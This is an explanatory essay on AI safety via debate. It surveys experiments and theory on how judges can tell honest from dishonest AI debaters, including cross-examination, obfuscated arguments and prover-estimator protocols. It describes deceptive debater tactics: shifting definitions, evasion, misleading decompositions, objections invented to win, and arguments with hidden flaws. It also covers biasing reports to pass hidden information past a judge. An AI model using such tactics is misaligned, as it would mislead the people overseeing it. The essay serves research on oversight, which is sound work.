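| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to summarise. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. No person checked Claude's coding of the verdicts, though a fall from 82% to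 31% is hard to attribute to noise.

In one successful debate, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program's check for impossible totals was too loose. The smallest possible total for a tree with three nodes is 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge had approved the program when it saw the answer alone, but after reading the objection, it worked through a small case that neither debater had tried and rejected the program.

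In another debate, the critic raised an equally good objection, correctly telling the gpt-oss judge that the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that listed a special case for zero, which the program did not have, and approved the answer with 99% confidence. Real objections and refutations are of little use to a judge like this.

These results don't support the illustrative 52%. Adding a critic did not make the judge reject a larger share of correct answers in any of the five pairings. For example, wrongful rejections went from 3.5% of all verdicts to 3.4% for the larger Qwen pair, and from 10.3% to 7.5% for the smaller one. This is probably because the critic had no need to invent faults. It could agree with the proposer, and its instructions said it would lose if it objected to an answer that the judge then accepted.

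Because the critics were also free not to object, an objection was itself evidence that the answer was wrong. By Elasky and colleagues' counts, the larger Qwen critic objected to about 5% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones, so it was roughly fifteen times as likely to object if the answer was wrong. The smaller Qwen critic objected to 16% of correct answers and 63% of wrong ones, a ratio of about four. A critic that must always object has a ratio of one. These results are therefore of little use for predicting how a critic would behave if it were rewarded for rejections.

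Even these critics sometimes invented faults, more often where checking took more work. Spurious objections to correct answers appeared in 0.8% and 1.7% of the puzzle debates, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make an invented rule plausible when several worked examples contradict it. An invented step-by-step account of a program looks plausible to a reader who isn't running the program.

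In one such case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, and so reached the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic responded by repeating the same trace. A serial objector would have raised a new objection instead, but the judge's problem is much the same, because someone has to follow the code to see that the proposer's reply settles the matter.

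Judges can also raise weak objections themselves. In a debate about a correct program, both debaters described the code accurately, but the judge rejected the program for a supposed bug that the line directly above ruled out. Its prompt included instructions to verify the answer independently, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent counterexamples. When they removed such instructions, the same judge did better at consultancy, and debate's advantage for that pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is probably the fairer estimate.

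Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Only the smallest judge changed its verdict often. The later speeches moved 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, with almost no effect on its error rate. So in these debates a critic gained very little from more turns. But nobody had trained these critics to win, and a critic that is free to agree has little reason to raise a new objection after losing one.

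### How presentation sways human judges

In the cost-of-reply model, the 10% represents a judge's tendency to accept a claim for reasons other than its truth. No experiment has measured this tendency for unanswered objections, but there is good evidence that people who judge debates respond to things other than the evidence presented.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and each gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. There were 68 debates, based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used a manipulation, which was either anchoring the judge on facts from its opening, arguing with logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing at greater length. The other four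 debates had no manipulation. The side that was right used each manipulation in some debates and the side that was wrong used it in others, so the experimenters could separate its effect from the effect of truth.

In the pooled data, the manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another. The pooled figure may also overstate the effect of manipulation in general, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other.

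None of the manipulations was a run of objections, and the rules barred debaters from introducing new evidence in a rebuttal, which would stop many serial objectors. The closest was length, since the longer speeches added a supporting reason. Its interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3 points, which includes zero, so it is only weak support for the idea that giving more reasons persuades judges. The pooled result supports the broader point that the chance of persuading a judge with something other than a good reason is well above zero, even when an opponent can reply.

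People were also poor at noticing the manipulation. They reported biased argument in 55% of the manipulated debates and in 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate correctly named the side responsible. People who named it correctly chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been more likely to call it biased.

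Speaking order seemed to matter more than any manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to order because they balanced the order across the stories. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so balancing cannot separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories, which could account for the whole difference. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, compared with 51% and 29% in the other two.

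An earlier experiment suggested the opposite, that taking turns favours the second speaker, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had its debaters speak simultaneously. For now, it would be unwise to design a protocol around either result. These results also don't show how much the payments critic would gain from having the last word.

Debate can still make human judges more accurate overall. In the same experiment, people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Hearing both sides can evidently lead a weak enough judge to abandon correct beliefs.

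Relying on physical evidence may also have helped judges in the detective debates. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. The pattern did not hold in the easiest story, so it may not be general. But many of the judges who got the necklace story wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets, which showed only that he could have hidden the necklace.

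## Evasion, shifting definitions and cross-examination

The heel marks in the necklace story kept the same meaning throughout the debate, but words can change meaning. A debater who can redefine a word after hearing the objection to it may never have to concede anything. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people play both sides of an AI debate.

### Physics debates between people

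The people stood in for highly capable AI models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argued in *Writeup* that a company that pays a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy, incorrect answers, and that rewarding a superhuman model for lay approval would go wrong in the same way. If they could find debate rules that made human experts helpful, similar rules might work for training AI.

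One expert honestly defended the correct answer throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need concepts more than calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and then melts into that much water. But a debater can easily make a wrong answer sound plausible to someone who hasn't worked this out.

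In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers hired through the website Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues worried that the workers were rushing, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers decided that honesty needed a clear, systematic advantage, so they set a target of judges picking the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They became convinced that their existing procedure would not meet that target.

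Barnes and her colleagues gave no accuracy figures, and she later told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for their work. They had people play the game strategically, watched what went wrong and changed the rules. This is good evidence of the tactics people try, but very weak evidence of how often any particular rule defeats those tactics.

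### Avoiding the point

In the 2018 game, the honest debater wins by steering the debate towards the flaw in the other side's argument, as Bob does when he names the half of the range with a false count of primes. In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often steered the debate away from the flaw. Some ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had dealt with, so debaters could ignore one with little penalty. In many debates, each side just repeated slightly different versions of its most convincing point.

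In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, offered one possible meaning, and then asked its own question about a different part of the problem. Barnes and colleagues read this as stalling while trying to regain control of the debate. Like the payments critic's next objection, the counter-question moves the discussion on before anyone has settled the previous point.

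A judge who took careful notes would notice more of this, but Barnes thought reading comprehension was only part of the problem. She asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, each saying the other has made a mistake. However closely you listen, you don't know which alleged mistake to pursue.

Dishonest debaters could also gain an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, so that a series of individually true claims led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking such an argument than when they built their own. The later rules therefore had both debaters present an argument and write at the same time.

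### Recursion on one challenged claim

The first remedy was recursion, which makes one disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round. The rules were roughly as follows.

1. Each debater writes an argument of two to four claims. The argument must fit in 250 characters, including the statement it supports.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument. They can raise as many as they like, but the objections must fit in another 250 characters.
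3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, the debater accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.
5. The debate stops at a preset number of rounds, or earlier if nobody has challenged an objection. The judge then decides the final round and reads the previous rounds only for context.

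Under these rules a debater cannot ignore an objection, and the judge no longer has to remember which ones are still open. The payments critic would also have to stop after one refutation. Suppose it objects to the timing, the rounding and the stale cache together, and the proposer challenges all three objections. If the next round is about timing and the critic loses, the debate ends.

The critic also loses if the cache fault is real. Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose the objection for the next round, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. A dishonest proposer would choose the weakest of the three objections. An honest critic should therefore raise only objections it is sure of, which is reasonable to ask of a critic that has finished thinking but harsh on one that thinks aloud. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano mention choosing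 at random between the two debaters' preferences. They found that this let a dishonest debater return to the same question indefinitely, and they added a small penalty for choosing.

Recursion also leaves a losing debater with a reason to raise weak objections. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The debater loses almost nothing if a spurious objection fails, because they would probably have lost anyway.

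The problem that worried Barnes and colleagues most, however, came from the narrowness of the rounds. A round about one small claim leaves out most of the argument around it, and 250 characters are too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. When they tried to make a dishonest debater commit to a specific claim, the debater could often interpret the claim to suit whichever part of the argument was under attack.

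### Two meanings of "displacement"

The main example was an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

For example, suppose the tub is full and the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, so it pushes aside 90 litres of water. At first, ice takes up 80 of those litres and the bubble takes up the other 10. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until it takes up all 90 litres. The total is still 90 litres, so nothing spills. But "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

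| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 80 litres | 90 litres | True | Does not follow |
| Ice and air | 90 litres | 90 litres | False | Would follow |

Neither meaning of "displacement" supports both steps. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says they meant the displacement of the ice, which does increase. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater switches to the other meaning, under which an increase would cause a spill. Each round deals with only one step, so the judge sees a reasonable defence each time and may never notice that the two defences rely on different definitions.

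This is goalpost shifting, but it is very hard to see because the debater appears to defend the same sentence throughout. The honest debater can explain the switch to the judge, but the explanation takes up much of the character limit and is hard to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch didn't seem to work reliably. They also couldn't tell judges to rule against anyone who made an ambiguous statement, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters make them too.

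The honest debater can ask the dishonest debater what they mean, but the question is hard to time. Once the dishonest debater knows which step is under attack, they can choose the convenient meaning. Asking earlier takes up some of the judge's limited attention, and an argument may contain many phrases that need clarifying. For example, "displacement" could also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the waterline, and "weight" has more than one meaning in physics.

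### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would need. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because nobody can anticipate every question from an opponent who is looking for a gap. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led the team to put the question instead to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

In cross-examination, each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy about the statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters, and the copy hasn't seen anything that came after the statement. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge the most useful answer. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange the opponent quotes.

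Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. In effect, this extends a commitment store to things a debater has not yet said.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. The saved copy has no information about which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack.

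If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step. The water spills over only if the total increases, which doesn't follow from the ice taking up more room under the water.

If the opponent usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater disputes the first step. The air doesn't sink lower in the water when it leaves the iceberg, and the combined displacement doesn't change.

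In the last case, the copy refuses to answer or says that neither option is correct. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet any complaint about it, and then show the judge a quotation in which the copy is still evasive. This is the least convincing of the three, because it depends on the judge recognising evasion, which judges in the free-text debates often failed to do. It is also sometimes correct to reject a question as badly framed. But a debater whose copy would not say whether a claim is true cannot easily rely on that claim later, since the opponent can quote the refusal.

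If a copy chooses between the two meanings at random, there is only a 1 in 512 chance that its ten answers all agree, so the honest debater will almost certainly have a contradiction to show the judge. Even a copy that gives its less common answer only one time in ten has about a 65% chance of contradicting itself in ten answers.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest debater. If an honest model misreads a question one time in twenty, an opponent that asks it ten times has about a 40% chance of finding a contradiction, and can show the judge only the wrong answer. Telling the judge how all ten answers were divided would be fairer, but it would give the judge more to read.

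Barnes and colleagues also give an example from the prime-counting game. There are four primes up to 10, but a liar claims five, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if it includes 5, which the first count already included. The honest debater asks a saved copy to define "between" with inequality signs. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the liar's second count is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

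### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Barnes and colleagues used it to extend Irving and colleagues' result from PSPACE, the problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time. If the answer to a NEXP problem is yes, it has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, but the proof may be exponentially long, which is too long for a judge to read.

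The gain comes from the same kind of ambiguity as in the iceberg debate. Suppose a liar misstates the result of a very long computation. In the original game, the honest debater asks what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point and attacks whichever half contains an error, narrowing the dispute as in the prime count. This works if the liar can write out the contents of the memory. If the contents are longer than the whole debate, the liar can only describe them loosely, and the description may fit an enormous number of exact states. Some of these follow correctly from the beginning and others lead correctly to the false result, but none does both, so the honest debater can't tell which half to attack.

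With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent from the start of the game for single digits of the halfway state. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it has to answer as though it had chosen the entire state in advance. The honest debater can then find the half with the error and repeat the process on that half. The dispute eventually narrows to one step that involves only a few digits, which the judge can check.

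This result rests on very strong assumptions: the debaters have unlimited computing power, and each knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can predict what the saved copy will answer. Nobody expects AI systems to have unlimited computing power, but the hope was that clever shortcuts would let them find flaws in arguments far too large to write out. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, which is roughly the problems for which a debater can write out the whole proof and a judge can check it using random numbers. Cross-examination cannot help an honest debater who knows that a long argument is wrong but doesn't know where the flaw is.

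Another theoretical difficulty is that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though the opponent is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are identical, and teammates lose if their moves differ but can't agree on a move in secret. Any reasoning that leads one player to choose rock is available to the opponents, who will choose paper. Barnes and colleagues think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training on it might therefore never converge.

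### Substitutes for copying a person

Since nobody can save a copy of a human debater, Barnes and colleagues devised two ways to approximate one.

The first is backtracking. Suppose Alice asks Bob about an earlier statement and he gives an answer she didn't expect. The debate returns to the round in which he made the statement. Bob confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to choose a different attack. Once they finish a debate without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which is as good as if both had committed to their definitions at the start.

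A debater who is about to lose can abuse this rule by making serial objections to the procedure, claiming surprise at one answer after another so that the debate never reaches a verdict. Barnes and colleagues responded by asking the debaters to play in good faith. They argued that this was acceptable because the rule only imitates something a computer could do automatically. That seems right, but because the debaters were asked not to abuse the rule, debates played under it cannot show how a debater determined to stall would behave under cross-examination.

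The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. As they debate, Alice and Bob also write notes about what they mean, and the judge doesn't see these notes. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then comes back, reads the debate only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. If Bob has been consistent, the two answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance.

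Barnes and colleagues had not tried this version, and a reader of *Writeup* found a serious flaw in it. A coin toss comes out right half the time, so any debater who thinks they have less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should make a challenge, whether or not they suspect anything. The reader concluded that the rules must give a spurious challenge almost no chance of winning. Another suggestion was to use yes-or-no questions and let Alice win outright if Bob and his partner disagree, but Alice could then ask a question so obscure that even honest partners would probably answer it differently. The December update describes a simpler version, in which the partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a good reason to leave their partners clear notes.

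Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people to play against trained honest debaters. She wanted people who were very good at argument and deception and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. This was only a pilot, and by December she and Christiano were concentrating on arguments whose flaws neither side can locate. They never published a success rate for cross-examination.

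### Fresh claims

Cross-examination would work well against some of the tactics in the payments debate. When the critic has seen the lock and demands a proof instead, the proposer could ask a copy of the critic from before it saw the lock, "Would a lock on every transfer settle this?" If the copy says yes, the later demand contradicts it. Cross-examination would also work against a proposer who falls back on a nightly repair job. The critic could question a copy of the proposer saved when it first claimed that transfers don't change the total. That copy would probably say that it meant the total at any time of day, because it didn't yet know that it would need until night to restore the money.

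The critic that moves from timing to rounding to a stale cache doesn't contradict itself. Its claim about the cache is new, and a copy of it saved after the timing objection could truthfully say that the program might have other faults. The proposer might ask that copy whether it would accept the program if the lock worked. A yes would commit the critic to resting its case on timing, but the critic can reasonably say no. Cross-examination deters a critic from changing the meaning of a claim, but not from dropping the claim and making another.

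The reader who criticised the team version predicted a similar escape, in which a debater argues that a point is irrelevant as soon as they realise they are trapped on it. An opponent who anticipates this can ask an earlier copy of the debater whether its argument depends on the point, but only for points the opponent already expects to win.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, identify a related weakness in a later mathematical version of debate with cross-examination. One debater goes through a computation and reports, for each step, the probability that the next digit is a 1. The opponent can stop the process and dispute a report, and the judge then tests that report and decides the whole debate on the result. Because the opponent gets only one objection, this strongly deters spurious ones. But the first debater can bias every report by an amount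 too small for a dispute to succeed, and use the biases to send the judge information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues prove that the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and they propose an additional check for small discrepancies that persist across many reports. Their debater is passing on information rather than avoiding defeat, but the result still shows how a debater can pass a test of each individual statement while pursuing a strategy that only the whole series would reveal.

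*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) takes a more direct response to new claims from competitive debating. It combines ordinary timed questioning with a ban on new arguments in the last four speeches. Like the Dutch rule on exceptions, the ban would exclude real faults found late as well as invented ones.

### Tests with language models

Cross-examination should be much easier with language models than with people, because saving a copy of a model only requires keeping the transcript up to the relevant statement and asking the model to continue from there. But no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let language models question a saved copy of their opponent during a debate. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues gave their debaters this option.

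The closest experiments have models question each other for other purposes. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another about its claims to detect factual errors. This substantially improved detection, even though the examiner sometimes reasoned badly. The result suggests that questioning can expose inconsistency, but the model answering the questions had no opponent to defeat and no incentive to change its claims.

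*POIROT* (2026) describes a method for finding out which agent in a team of AI agents caused a failure. The agents first assess their own part in it, then share their assessments, and finally interrogate one another. Across nine combinations of models and benchmarks, self-assessment improved accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points, sharing the assessments reduced it by 12.9, and interrogation added only 0.4. On one benchmark, interrogation lowered accuracy more than any other step. These results are weak evidence about cross-examination in debate, because the agents had read one another's assessments before the questioning began. A copy of an agent saved before the sharing step would have had to answer without knowing what the others had said.

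## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Questioning a saved copy exposes a debater that knows more than it is saying, but it doesn't help when neither the debater nor its opponent can find the flaw in the debater's argument. Barnes and Christiano found that in the physics debates between people, a dishonest debater could often give a long argument for a wrong answer in which both sides knew that some step was false but neither could find it. They call this an obfuscated argument.

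The payments program could easily lead to an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer would expect it to be full of bugs but couldn't say where they are, and the programmer probably couldn't either. Suppose the payments proposer has done this, and an honest critic is nearly certain that the code loses money somewhere. The critic has no failing test to show, because its confidence comes from having read a lot of similar code. When the manager asks where the fault is, the critic can only guess timing, then rounding, then the stale cache, and the proposer refutes each guess. A critic that has no reason to doubt the program, and objects only because it is rewarded for objecting, could produce the same transcript.

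### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime.

The honest debater says that the number has factors. It runs a primality test, a fast calculation that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. To show that the test is reliable, the debater first proves a lemma, then proves that the lemma implies the test is always right when it classifies a number as having factors.

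The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. It picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows from its test that at least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that the error seems equally likely to be in either. To object to the right claim every time, the honest debater would need to know which side of X a factor lies on. About a thousand such answers, each halving the remaining range, would give it the factor. Factoring a number this size is much harder than testing whether it is prime, so an honest debater with ordinary computing power can't reliably identify the false claim. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always name the half with the false count because he could count the primes himself.

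The honest debater can say only that one of the two claims must be wrong, because it doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the honest proof. If the debaters keep breaking the arguments into smaller steps, the same disagreement recurs each time: one side is sure that a step is correct, and the other says it is only probably correct. Almost every step of the dishonest argument passes inspection, as does every step of the honest one.

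Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that it is sound. They were worried because their physics examples offered no such clue. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments looked like honest ones.

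In their recipe, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends this claim in the same way, and so on. Each time, the debater is either defending something true or gains another false assumption to build on.

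Barnes and Christiano decided against identifying such arguments by their length or by the fact that nobody would actually reason that way, because honest arguments can share both features. An honest expert often relies on instinct and has to construct a quite different argument for a layperson, which can also be very long. When they partly wrote out two honest arguments, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

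### One false step in 1,024

A logical construction shows how quickly the flaw becomes hard to find. Barnes and Christiano write it with nested implications, but an equivalent version using a coin toss is easier to follow.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, and someone has tossed a coin that nobody has looked at. The debater splits the claim in two:

1. Either the claim is true or the coin landed heads.
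2. Either the claim is true or the coin landed tails.

The coin can't have landed both ways, so if both statements hold, the claim must be true, and the split is valid. But because the claim is false, exactly one of the statements is false, and only someone who has seen the coin knows which.

The debater now splits both statements with new coins. The true statement produces two true ones, since "either this is true or the coin landed heads" is true however the coin landed. The false statement again produces one that is true and one that is false. However often the debater repeats this, exactly one of the final statements is false. A real debater would use uncertain statements about icebergs or software instead of coins.

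| Rounds of splitting | Final statements | Chance that 20 random checks find the false one | Checks needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 62.5% | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% | 524,288 |

After ten rounds, a judge who can check only 20 statements will find the flaw about 2% of the time. Otherwise she sees 20 correct statements, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. If she started at even odds, seeing no flaw should raise her confidence in the argument only from 50% to 50.5%.

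Choosing the checks more cleverly wouldn't solve the judge's problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for arguments of this kind when each final statement needs its own check. If an argument has 1,024 final statements that must all be true, any procedure using 20 checks will accept a sound version and some flawed version with probabilities that differ by at most 20/1,024. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the judge needs about 820 checks. The limit holds even if an honest critic helps the judge choose them.

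### Why neither simple rule works

A rule could require the critic to name the flaw or concede. The recursive debates in the physics experiments worked roughly like this, since the critic had to win on one objection. Against the argument with 1,024 final statements, a critic that names one at random is right once in 1,024 debates. Even if the judge lets it name 20, the dishonest proposer wins 98% of the time. A proposer trained under this rule would learn to write long arguments with flaws that it cannot find either. It would have no reason to look for them, because knowing more about its own mistake would let the critic get more out of it by questioning.

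The opposite rule is to accept "there is a flaw somewhere" as an objection. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can then win by telling the truth. But any critic can make this objection to any long argument, and a proposer with a sound argument of 1,024 steps can't refute it without going through nearly all of them. A critic can then stick to one vague objection instead of raising a series of them.

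A compromise between the two rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the judge decides from her 20 checks, using a rule that accepts sound arguments 90% of the time. By Li and colleagues' limit, she will accept some flawed arguments at least 88% of the time.

To do better, she would need to know whether the critic could have found a flaw if there were one. If so, the critic's failure to find one would be good evidence that the argument is sound. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's update suggested holding a separate debate about this question, and Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step. But Barnes worried that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without having an argument that would convince a layperson.

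Nobody knows how often the problem would arise in practice. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes thought it plausible that her recipe would fail for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

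### What debate can no longer promise

The early theoretical results gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest critic could always find the false step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to do in that case. In one protocol, a debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and its opponent points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation the opponent chose, its claimed result and its two inputs, which comes to only 23 bits for a computation with about a million operations. The paper proves that, for essentially everything debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the judge can rely on reading so little only if the opponent knows which operation is wrong.

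This is why a judge can decide only problems in the class MA when the debaters have ordinary computing power. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a clever but untrustworthy wizard, has to write out his whole proof for Arthur to check. The judge can no longer trust a huge argument after seeing only a few of its branches.

The loss also matters outside complexity theory. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument a layperson could check step by step. A model that has learned useful shortcuts from its training data may be in the same position.

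Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2024, requires one debater to write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. The other debater points to a single step, and the judge checks it. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than the task requires, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. A flaw can't stay hidden, because a critic can go through the steps. For the payments program, though, the proposer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

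If the debaters save work by leaving out steps and expanding only the disputed ones, obfuscation becomes a problem again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this protocol, explores a possible remedy that resembles cross-examination. The critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the product's factors. Because the critic knows the answer, it can show that the proposer is only pretending to be able to solve such problems. The post also gives a counterexample, a type of problem for which nobody can efficiently produce a question together with its answer. A reader added that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the proposer only if the judge knew that the two problems were equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to make that work.

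### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) replace the critic, who had to find the flaw, with an *estimator*, which estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The proposer, now called the *prover*, then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released a first version of the paper in June 2025. Three later co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found an error in its main theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

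The revised protocol works as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover receives a small starting payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the current claim into subclaims.
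3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. This tests whether the new estimates fit the old one. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, minus the old probability. If it said "too high", it receives the opposite amount, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing.
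5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. At the end, the prover again says in which direction the estimate is wrong. A copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the last piece of evidence, and the human judge's verdict on it replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes increase each round by a factor that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ (rho), so a gain or loss near the end outweighs everything before it.

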